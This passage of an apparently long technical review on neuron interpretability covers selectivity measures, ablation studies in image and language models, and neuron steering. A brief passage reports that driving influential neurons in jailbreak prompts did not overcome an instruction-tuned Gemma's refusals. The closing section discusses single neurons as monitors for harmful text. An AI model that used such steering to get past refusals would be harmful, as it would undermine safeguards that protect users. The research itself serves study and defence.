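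The size of such a collapse also depends on the measure used. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) zeroed a few individual weights that earlier work had identified as critical. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on an easy multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%. Zeroing weights chosen by magnitude in five other models had no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily important.

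A third group of neurons acts through values that researchers often ignore. Where ReLU would turn a negative weighted sum into zero, modern activation functions turn it into a small negative number. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose weighted sums were furthest from a normal distribution, and replaced only the negative sums with zero.

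This sharply reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tests of grammar. To raise perplexity by the same amount with the neurons closest to a normal distribution, they had to treat about 40% of each layer. Treating those neurons left accuracy on the grammar tests largely intact but raised the average error rate on eight other benchmarks by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the small group. So the small group matters particularly for grammar.

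Kong and colleagues measured the shape of each neuron's distribution and how far apart it placed similar inputs, but not d′ for a named feature. These neurons may well have clean features. They tend to separate words such as determiners and prepositions from similar inputs, so testing for those categories might show a high d′. Someone who looked only at the texts with the strongest positive activations would probably miss it.

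### Can one find the right features without looking at later layers?

The post from Apollo Research argues more generally that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, including looking at individual neurons, tend to find features that describe the activations well. The model may not use those features in its computations.

In one of its examples, ten ReLU neurons receive a number x, and a weighted sum of their activations approximates x². Later layers receive only this sum. One of the neurons might compute ReLU(x − 3), which is active exactly when x is above 3. This neuron would have an AUC of 1 for "x is above 3", and removing it would spoil the approximation. But the network uses only the value of x², not the fact that x is above 3. A neuron can therefore separate a feature perfectly and affect the output even though the network doesn't use that feature.

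Given red and blue squares and circles, a sparse autoencoder would tend to learn four units, one for each combination, because then only one unit is active at a time. The model's later layers might instead use colour and shape separately, and a signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show whether they do. If the four kinds are equally common, a neuron whose activation is 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else has a d of 1.4 for "red" and infinity for "red square". The second label describes the neuron better, but later layers could still be adding its activation to that of a neuron for red circles and using only the colour.

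Several readers replied that *activation space interpretability may be doomed* proves less than its title suggests. A layer's activations contain everything the model uses from that point on, so they're a sensible place to start. Knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if it handles colour and shape separately. One can also add the effects of the red-square and red-circle units to get the effect of red. Researchers can change a feature's value and check whether the output changes, which helps to exclude structure that exists only in the data.

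The post's defenders answered that the original neurons already represent the activations without loss, so preserving the information can't be enough to make a decomposition good. If a researcher has to consult later layers to put the pieces together correctly, they said, then studying one layer alone hasn't worked. They conceded that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

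Both sides can be right because they have different goals. A partial decomposition gives researchers candidates to test, and a red-square unit might be good enough for someone who wants to know when a model has seen a red square. The decomposition is less useful for working out a mechanism, because that layer's activations don't show whether the candidates are the pieces the model combines.

### Five criteria for a monosemantic neuron

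This disagreement affects what people mean by "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes five criteria that researchers use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language captures its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Splitting it into smaller components isn't possible.

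A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper argues that some of them are inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It treats two conditions as part of what monosemanticity is. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and breaking the unit down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

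The three-neuron network suggests why detection isn't enough. R fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects the feature perfectly and is easy to describe, but it corresponds to nothing the network uses. Q would fail any test as a detector of the feature, yet its single causal role is to carry the noise that the network subtracts. On this account, a high d′ is part of the evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, and the rest has to come from an experiment on the network's output.

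The chosen level of detail matters for neurons like InceptionV1's dog-head detector, which responds to heads facing either way. Splitting the neuron into left-facing and right-facing parts may add nothing to an explanation of how the network recognises dogs, but it is essential for explaining how the network handles orientation. The same neuron could therefore count as monosemantic for the first purpose but not the second.

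## What happened when selective neurons were removed from image networks?

Removing a selective neuron from an image classifier usually made little difference to overall accuracy, though it could badly damage the recognition of a few classes. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2018 and 2020, in the first extensive tests of whether selective neurons matter. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the same disputes came up again with language models.

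### Removing one neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each neuron, they calculated the class selectivity index, then set the neuron's activation to zero on every test image and measured how much the network's loss rose. In the convolutional networks, they counted a whole feature map as one neuron.

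Removing selective neurons did not do the most damage, as it should have if the networks relied mainly on them. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective neurons tended to do more damage. On ImageNet, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons by setting their activations to zero throughout, although they found that replacing neurons with their average activation was more damaging in the CIFAR-10 networks.

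Morcos and colleagues also had indirect evidence against selective neurons. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each neuron's activations during training, made networks more robust to removals and their neurons less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead researchers. The batch normalisation result is weak evidence of harm, because the technique changes a lot besides selectivity.

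### Small overall losses, large losses for some classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a neuron's importance. They removed neurons from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

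Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. If removing a neuron lowered accuracy by 1 point in every class, the average would fall by 1 point, about 16 times as much, although no class would change dramatically. Measuring overall accuracy therefore favours neurons that help a little with every class. Some classes also improve slightly after a removal, which offsets part of the loss in the average. Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, since a loss of 23 points in one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points.

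The largest accuracy drop across 365 classes will tend to be large even when the removed neuron is unremarkable, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison. They rotated a layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Removing a neuron usually produced a larger maximum drop than removing a random direction. For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points, though no removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

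Zhou and colleagues considered selectivity a good predictor of the worst loss. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) disagreed in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review of methods shared with neuroscience. They put the rank correlation at only about 0.22. More selective neurons did tend to cause larger losses when removed, and some were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, so selectivity is a poor guide to any particular neuron's importance.

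Selectivity was better at predicting which class would lose the most accuracy when a neuron was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on neurons from three networks to predict that class from each neuron's selectivity for every class. On neurons from two other networks, it picked the correct class out of 365 38% of the time, far better than guessing. The bed neuron shows one reason for the errors, since the network has no "bed" class and a bed is a clue to several kinds of scene.

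They also removed groups of neurons, at each step choosing the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. This shows that accuracy on a class can depend on a few neurons, but the procedure chose those neurons by how much their removal reduced accuracy, not by their selectivity.

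The same pattern has since appeared in an audio model. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing class-specific neurons made the model worse at recognizing angry and happy speech but hardly affected its recognition of other emotions. Silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

### Comparing neurons in different layers

Part of the dispute comes from analysing neurons from different layers together. Class selectivity generally rises towards the output, but removing a late neuron usually does less damage than removing an early one. Suppose two early neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two late neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing each lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage, but across all four neurons selectivity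 and damage are negatively correlated, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained fully connected networks on three image datasets, with 35 to 50 random starts for each set-up. They then removed neurons in order of how informative their activations were about the class. When they ranked all of an MNIST network's neurons together, removing the least informative ones first did more harm than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, the more informative neurons generally mattered more, at least in networks with ReLU.

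The researchers removed neurons cumulatively because redundancy can hide the effect of removing just one. In one layer of 500 neurons, they had to remove roughly the top 250 in the ranking to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports redundant neurons, as well as neurons that matter to most classes, to a few or not at all.

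Simpson's paradox can't explain everything, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately. In the CIFAR-10 network, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, because their convolutional networks used it and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that did.

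### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other weights were trained on the assumption that it would be there. It can't show whether the network could have learned the task without selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed the training itself in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They used the loss function

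loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

where a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. They trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting.

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
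| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 2.5 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity gave much worse results. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest reward tested (α = 0.1) significantly lowered accuracy, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy had fallen 5 percentage points by α = 0.7. Some of its neurons had stopped responding to any image, but switching to an activation function that prevents this didn't restore the accuracy.

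A network could reduce the penalty without its neurons becoming worse at separating classes, because adding a positive constant to every activation lowers the index but leaves d′ unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure d′, but they did measure the share of a neuron's strongest activations that came from the class most common among them. The penalty also lowered that share, which adding a constant can't do.

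Selectivity could also move from single neurons into combinations of neurons. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer that made its coordinates as selective as possible. They generally recovered less selectivity from the penalised networks. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable amount hardly changed, so some of the selectivity there may have moved into combinations of neurons.

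These experiments show that image classifiers can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn, but not that ordinary networks make no use of their selective neurons. A network trained under the penalty might recognise bedrooms well without a bed neuron, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues tested did rely on one. The reason rewarding selectivity hurt performance is also unclear. The selective neurons themselves might be harmful, or the training signal might pull the weights away from values that suit the task.

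Leavitt and Morcos went further in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), suggesting that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, class-selective neurons matter most in the first rounds of training, and those in a finished network are largely left over from that period. Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty throughout training with little harm, so the importance of early selectivity probably depends on the network and dataset.

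### Selectivity for other features

A class is only one kind of feature. A curve detector responds to curves in cups, wheels and faces, so its class selectivity may be low even if its d′ for curves is high. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes and didn't know whether their results would hold for other features.

Selectivity for at least one simple feature, the orientation of edges, may matter for classification. In a 2018 paper that Leavitt and Morcos discuss, Jumpei Ukita found that removing highly orientation-selective neurons damaged classification more than removing less selective ones. According to Amjad and colleagues, the effect came mainly from early layers, which makes sense if later layers build many different objects out of the same edges.

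But selectivity for a low-level feature doesn't guarantee importance either. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied neurons selective for speckle, a grainy distortion of images, by restoring their activations instead of removing the neurons. Restoring the activations of 36 speckle-selective neurons alone didn't improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

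### How much comes from the strongest activations?

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the few images that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect those images account for. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image in ImageNet's validation set. They ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful.

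| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block of layers | Share of effect, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% of activations accounts for about eight times as much of the effect as an average image, but there are very few such images. An ImageNet class has only 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Even if a typical neuron's 50 strongest activations all came from one class, more than 98% of its effect would be on other images. The neuron would have excellent precision for that class at a high threshold, but the class label would leave out most of what the neuron does.

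The weaker activations can also correspond to a different concept. One neuron in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, chosen to predict its activation over the whole range. The exact shares depend on using zero as the replacement value, because zeroing a neuron changes nothing on images where it is already inactive, whereas replacing its activation with the average would affect those images too.

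### Neurons compared with principal components

Even a complete description of every neuron may be an inefficient way to describe a layer. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. A principal component is a weighted combination of neurons. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible at right angles to the earlier ones. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, their first principal component captures 95% of their total variance, while each neuron has half of it.

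In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same amount with single neurons took the 2,782 with the highest variance. Some gap was expected, because no other set of 42 directions can explain more variance than the top 42 principal components. But a gap this large means that the layer's neurons are strongly correlated, so studying them one by one involves a lot of repetition.

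Variance doesn't show whether the network uses a direction, so Dey and colleagues also removed components and neurons and measured the effect on accuracy. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. This is better evidence than variance that the components matter, although each one also contains more of the layer's activity than a neuron does. The highest-variance neurons also aren't necessarily the most selective or important.

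In a test of interpretability, 22 people saw two sequences of images for each principal component or neuron. One sequence was ordered along that direction and the other was shuffled, and people had to pick the one that changed coherently. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. This tests whether people can see a gradual change, not whether the direction corresponds to a single feature. A principal component can mix several features that tend to occur together, so it may have a low signal-to-noise ratio for each of them.

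## What happened when selective neurons were removed or driven in language models?

When researchers removed neurons that separate a feature well, language models usually changed in the expected direction, but often by very little. Driving neurons, meaning setting their activations to chosen values or adding extra copies of their output vectors, had much larger effects. These effects are weaker evidence of what the neurons do in normal use.

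Ait Hou and Hwa came closest to testing the signal-to-noise ratio directly, because they chose neurons by Cohen's d and then removed them. Their features were word meanings, such as whether "bank" refers to a lender or a riverside.

### Word form as a confound

They first had to separate the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of the word itself. They took 407 nouns and verbs from text in which people had labelled each word's meaning, and picked two unrelated meanings for each. They then compared pairs of sentences by how similar the MLP activations were at that word.

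| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Two sentences about lending banks | A lending bank and a riverbank |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount L to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds S. The two effects did seem to add up in this simple way. Ait Hou and Hwa's measure of the role of word form is then

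R = (L − S) / (L + S)

which is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if word and meaning matter equally. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Since L/S = (1 + R)/(1 − R), sharing a word mattered about 6.5 times as much as sharing a meaning at the start and still 1.8 times as much at the end. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the design probably underestimates S somewhat.

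Neurons that detect a word regardless of its meaning can be mislabeled as polysemantic. Such a neuron can have a high d for "this is the word *bank*" and a d near zero for "this is about lending". Without using the meaning labels, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to other words. In GPT-2, 67% of these word detectors hardly distinguished the word's two meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them well. Correcting for word detectors removed the polysemantic label from about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that had it.

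A low d between two meanings doesn't prove that a unit detects the word, though. For example, they take one sparse autoencoder unit's failure to distinguish the meanings of 232 words as evidence that it encodes word form. But the unit was active on 47.5% of all inputs, and a unit active that often will fail to distinguish most pairs of meanings, whatever it responds to.

### Removing the neurons that separate meanings

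For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated every neuron's absolute Cohen's d between sentences using one meaning and sentences using the other. They called a neuron "sense-selective" if d was above 2, and "sense-blind" if d was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. The cutoff for selective neurons was much stricter than Cohen's own threshold for a large effect, which was 0.8, although they describe 2 as the conventional threshold. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

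Some of those neurons may have passed by chance, because there were only 5 to 15 sentences per meaning. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed and carry no information about the meaning, its d will exceed 2 about 0.03% of the time with ten sentences per meaning, but about 1.3% of the time with five. In GPT-2, between 0.7% and 0.9% of neurons passed, depending on the layer. So most of the neurons that passed are probably truly selective for words with ten or more sentences per meaning, but for words with five, most could have passed by chance.

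The main experiment removed 142 neurons at a time from GPT-2, about 0.4% of its MLP neurons, for each of 53 words. Removing a neuron meant replacing its activation at the word with its average over the dataset. The comparison groups had the same number of neurons in each layer. The experiment measured specificity as the absolute difference between the change in perplexity on sentences with one meaning of the word and the change on sentences with the other.

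| Neurons removed | Specificity | Change in perplexity, meaning A | Change in perplexity, meaning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Both selective groups mainly affected the meaning they were selective for, as expected if the model uses them. On average, their specificity was 6.6 times that of the blind group and 5 times that of the random group. The evidence is much stronger for meaning B than for meaning A. Removing random neurons lowered perplexity on meaning A by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 increase from removing the neurons selective for it. Repeating the experiment with many random groups would show how often a specificity of 0.66 occurs by chance.

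A second measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities changed overall after the removal. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons produced 3 to 5 times as much divergence as removing the other groups. The divergences were tiny, between 0.0001 and 0.001. For comparison, shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 52% and 48% gives a divergence of about 0.0008. Removing the selective neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling the meanings apart by 8 percentage points from 73%, while removing the blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point.

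In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, removing selective neurons had only 1.2 to 2.1 times the effect of removing the others. Larger models may have more neurons that carry the same distinction, so each small group matters less. Alternatively, a d above 2 may be a worse guide to importance in these models. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The selective neurons were also more useful for detecting a word's meaning than for changing how the model handles it. Classifiers that used only selective neurons from GPT-2 identified the meaning of words in Wikipedia sentences 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for blind neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa also used ROME, a method that edits what a model has learned by changing MLP weights, to try to change the model's prediction for one meaning without affecting the other. Restricting the edit to selective neurons raised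 its selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically reliable improvement (p = 0.002).

### Neurons that recur across models

Another way to find neurons that might matter is to look for neurons that separately trained models share. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same 10 million tokens of text through pairs of language models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Two neurons, one from each model, count as a match if each correlates more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model. They call the matched neurons "Rosetta Neurons".

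Larger models have more of these neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Between two training runs of the smallest Pythia model tested, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) matched. Between two runs of a model with 98,304 neurons, 5,178 (5%) matched. Across model families, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches.

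The recurring neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed about the same. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity with excess kurtosis, which, unlike d, needs no labels. It is zero for a normal distribution and rises when a few values lie very far from the rest. They applied it to how strongly each neuron's output vector promotes each token in the model's vocabulary, and separately to the neuron's weighted sums before the nonlinearity. Both measurements showed the same trend.

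A neuron can have a high d′ but low kurtosis. Neuron A from earlier sections has a d′ of 3. If its feature occurs in half of all inputs, its activations form two humps of equal size, and their excess kurtosis is about −1. If the feature occurs in one input out of 1,000, the excess kurtosis is only 0.08, because the rare high values aren't extreme enough to have much effect. A neuron with a d′ of 10 for the same rare feature has an excess kurtosis of about 8. High kurtosis therefore indicates rare, very strong responses, and a neuron that cleanly separates a common feature will have low kurtosis.

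Selection could also explain part of the trend. If the matched neurons are roughly the cleanest ones in each model, the cleanest 5% of a large model will look better on average than the cleanest 17% of a small one, even if both models have the same overall mix of neurons.

Dravid and colleagues offer a different explanation, which uses a ratio close to the subject of this report. For each feature r, they define

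s = variance from feature r / (variance from other features + residual noise)

in the neuron that isolates the feature best. They assume that a network can increase this ratio for some features only at the expense of others, because the total over all features can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, N. They also assume that the benefit from a feature is its importance times log(1 + s), so that the first improvements to a noisy feature are worth the most. Finally, the importance of the feature ranked r falls as r to the power −β. The best allocation is then

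s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest.

With β = 2 and a budget of one unit per neuron, the cut-off for a layer of N neurons is 1 + √N. A layer with 10,000 neurons isolates about 100 features to some degree, and the tenth most important feature has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 101. With 40,000 neurons, the layer isolates about 200 features, and the tenth has a ratio of about 403. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore doubles the number of isolated features, so a smaller share of neurons is clean, though the clean ones have higher ratios.

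Clean neurons should also be easier to match across models. If the signal-to-noise ratio is s in both models and the noise is uncorrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is s/(1 + s), which is 0.99 at a ratio of 100 and 0.09 at a ratio of 0.1.

The explanation fits the observed trends, and simulated networks built from it reproduced them. But it assumes that training finds something like the best allocation, and Dravid and colleagues leave deriving this from how networks learn to future work. Their ratio also measures variance over all inputs, so unlike d′², it is lower for a rarer feature even when the neuron's d′ is the same.

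Dravid and colleagues set the activations of 2,672 recurring neurons to zero in Pythia-160M, or about 7% of the model's MLP neurons. For comparison, they did the same to five random draws of other neurons, each with the same number of neurons distributed the same way across layers. Removing the recurring neurons increased perplexity far more.

Matching by layer rules out the explanation that one group came from layers where neurons matter more. The difference could still arise because the recurring neurons have larger activations or larger output vectors. The experiment also compares two groups that differ in recurrence, so it can't show whether the more selective neurons within either group matter more.

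### The replacement value can reverse a ranking

Dravid and colleagues removed neurons by setting their activations to zero, while Ait Hou and Hwa used the average activation. A third method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that harms the model's performance least. The choice of method can change how the same neurons rank in importance.

Consider three neurons that each affect a separate output, and measure the damage as the average squared error in that output.

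- Neuron K has an activation of 5.1 on inputs with some feature and 4.9 on inputs without it, each half of the time. The output equals the activation.
- Neuron V varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Again the output equals the activation.
- Neuron T has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The output is 2 if the activation is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

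| Neuron | Error after setting it to zero | Error after setting it to its average | Error with the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 25.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

K seems most important under zero ablation, T under mean ablation and V under optimal ablation. K separates its feature perfectly, so its d′ is infinite, but the large error from setting K to zero comes almost entirely from losing its constant output of about 5, which is unrelated to the feature. Someone who used only zero ablation could easily and wrongly conclude that removing K has a large effect because K detects its feature so well.

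Mean ablation sets neuron T to its average activation of 1, a value it never otherwise takes. The later step treats this value as a detection, so the output is wrong on the 90% of inputs where T should be silent. This matters because the neurons researchers most want to test, clean detectors of rare features, are much like T.

Optimal ablation avoids both problems, because no constant could prevent the damage that remains. But it takes more work, because researchers have to search for each neuron's best constant, which may differ between datasets and measures of damage. The best constant also changes when other neurons are removed at the same time, so finding it for each neuron separately isn't enough for experiments that remove a group of neurons.

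All of these methods remove all the information the neuron carries about the input. To test a single feature, it is better to replace the activation with its value on a matched input that differs only in that feature. For K, this would change the output by 0.2.

### Do influential neurons have high ratios?

The studies so far started with selective neurons and looked for effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post based on about 20 hours of work, instead ranked the 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B by influence and then looked at their activations.

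The ranking is a form of attribution that uses two prompts. In one pair, the prompts were "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with San Francisco. For each neuron, the score is

score = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient

where the gradient is taken on the first prompt and shows how fast the logit of "Sacramento" rises relative to "Austin" as the neuron's activation increases. A neuron whose activation differs by 4 between the prompts and whose gradient is 0.5 has a score of 2. Copying its activation from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt should then shift the margin between the two answers by about 2 logits.

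Neurons with high scores tended to have sharper peaks. The post measured how far a neuron's most extreme activation in a prompt lies from its average there, in units of the neuron's standard deviation within that prompt. The mean was 7.95 for the top-ranked neurons and 4.13 for all neurons. The standard deviations were large, 11.62 and 4.29, so the groups overlap a great deal. Treating the groups as equal in size gives a Cohen's d of only about 0.44. The top-ranked neurons' standard deviation is also well above their mean, which suggests that a few neurons with very large peaks account for much of the difference.

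These peaks aren't signal-to-noise ratios for a feature. A neuron that always spikes on the word "is" would have a high peak in every prompt, even though its activation would carry no information about Texas or California.

The ranking also partly selects for sharp peaks. If a neuron has a tall spike on one token, its activation is more likely to differ strongly between two prompts, and that difference is half of the score. The post reports a correlation of 0.39 between the size of this difference and peak height. A fairer comparison would match the top-ranked neurons with neurons whose activations differ just as much between the prompts but whose gradients are near zero. If the influential neurons still had sharper peaks, there would be a real link between influence and a clear signal.

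Changing the top 100 neurons in a pair of jailbreak prompts shifted the margin between two possible first words by 11.06 logits, compared with 0.05 for 100 random neurons. A reader objected that this is unsurprising, because sorting neurons by gradient should turn up a small set with a large effect even if the neurons are random.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose the scores of all 239,616 neurons are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 logits, so that the model has no special neurons. The 100 highest scores would average about 0.036 and add up to 3.6 logits, while the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons would add up to about 0, give or take 0.1. The method should therefore produce a huge advantage over random neurons even if no neuron is special.

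The author replied that the score doesn't depend on the gradient alone, since many neurons with large gradients have activations that barely differ between the prompts, and these neurons don't transfer the answer. This explains why the score works better than its parts, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the score still predicts the effect that the experiment then measures. Choosing neurons on some prompts and testing them on others would be more informative.

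The gradient only describes small changes, so the predictions also become less accurate as the intervention grows. When the post's author copied activations from the San Francisco prompt, mostly through one dominant neuron in layer 19, the predicted shift was 7.7 logits and the actual shift was 5.7. In the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, changing the top neurons shifted the margin by 5 to 7 logits but didn't overcome the model's refusals. The study used one base model and a few families of prompts, which the author lists among its limits.

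### Changing a probe's answer and changing the model's

Researchers who drive selective neurons also have to choose where to measure the effect. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured it both inside the model and in its output, and got very different results.

They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked it to name which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement belonged to. For each trait, they scored every MLP neuron by average precision, using the neuron's value at the last token, and selected the top 30%. To push the model towards a trait, they set that trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about it. To push the model away, they set the same neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements.

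A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the trait from the residual stream, measured the effect inside the model. In layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, driving the selected neurons changed its prediction to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The prediction rarely changed to an untargeted trait.

The model's own answer was harder to change than the probe's. Even when Harada and Hamada drove the selected neurons in every layer, the model chose the intended trait at most about half of the time, and for some traits that rate hardly changed. The model often switched to extraversion instead. Driving only the neurons in layer 16 changed the probe's answer but almost never made the model give the intended one.

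The strong effect on the probe is partly to be expected, because Harada and Hamada chose the neurons and trained the probe with the same labels on the same 60 statements. Moving those neurons to extreme values therefore pushes the residual stream in the same directions that the probe uses. Later layers may rely on other directions, or they may compensate for the change, as in the examples of self-repair described earlier.

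The groups were also very large. Each contained 30% of Llama-3-8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, or nearly 138,000, so the five groups had to overlap. With only 60 statements, some neurons will score well by chance, and many of the rest must be only weakly selective. The experiment shows that driving 30% of the model's MLP neurons can bias its answer, but it shows little about what the most selective neurons do. The output was also a single word from a list of five, and Harada and Hamada leave longer, freely written answers to future work.

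### Detection and steering

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons with trained tools for safety work. They used neurons from open-weight models as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They chose each neuron by examining the passages that activate it, automated descriptions of it and its output vector, without training anything on labelled examples.

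The neurons were generally better detectors than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Since Shone and Dunlap considered both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output, the results don't show how well neurons chosen by separability alone would steer.

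If a neuron is reliably more active on harmful text, a monitoring program can use its activation to raise an alarm, whether or not any later layer uses the neuron. A trained classifier has an advantage because it can combine many neurons, including some that are poor detectors on their own.

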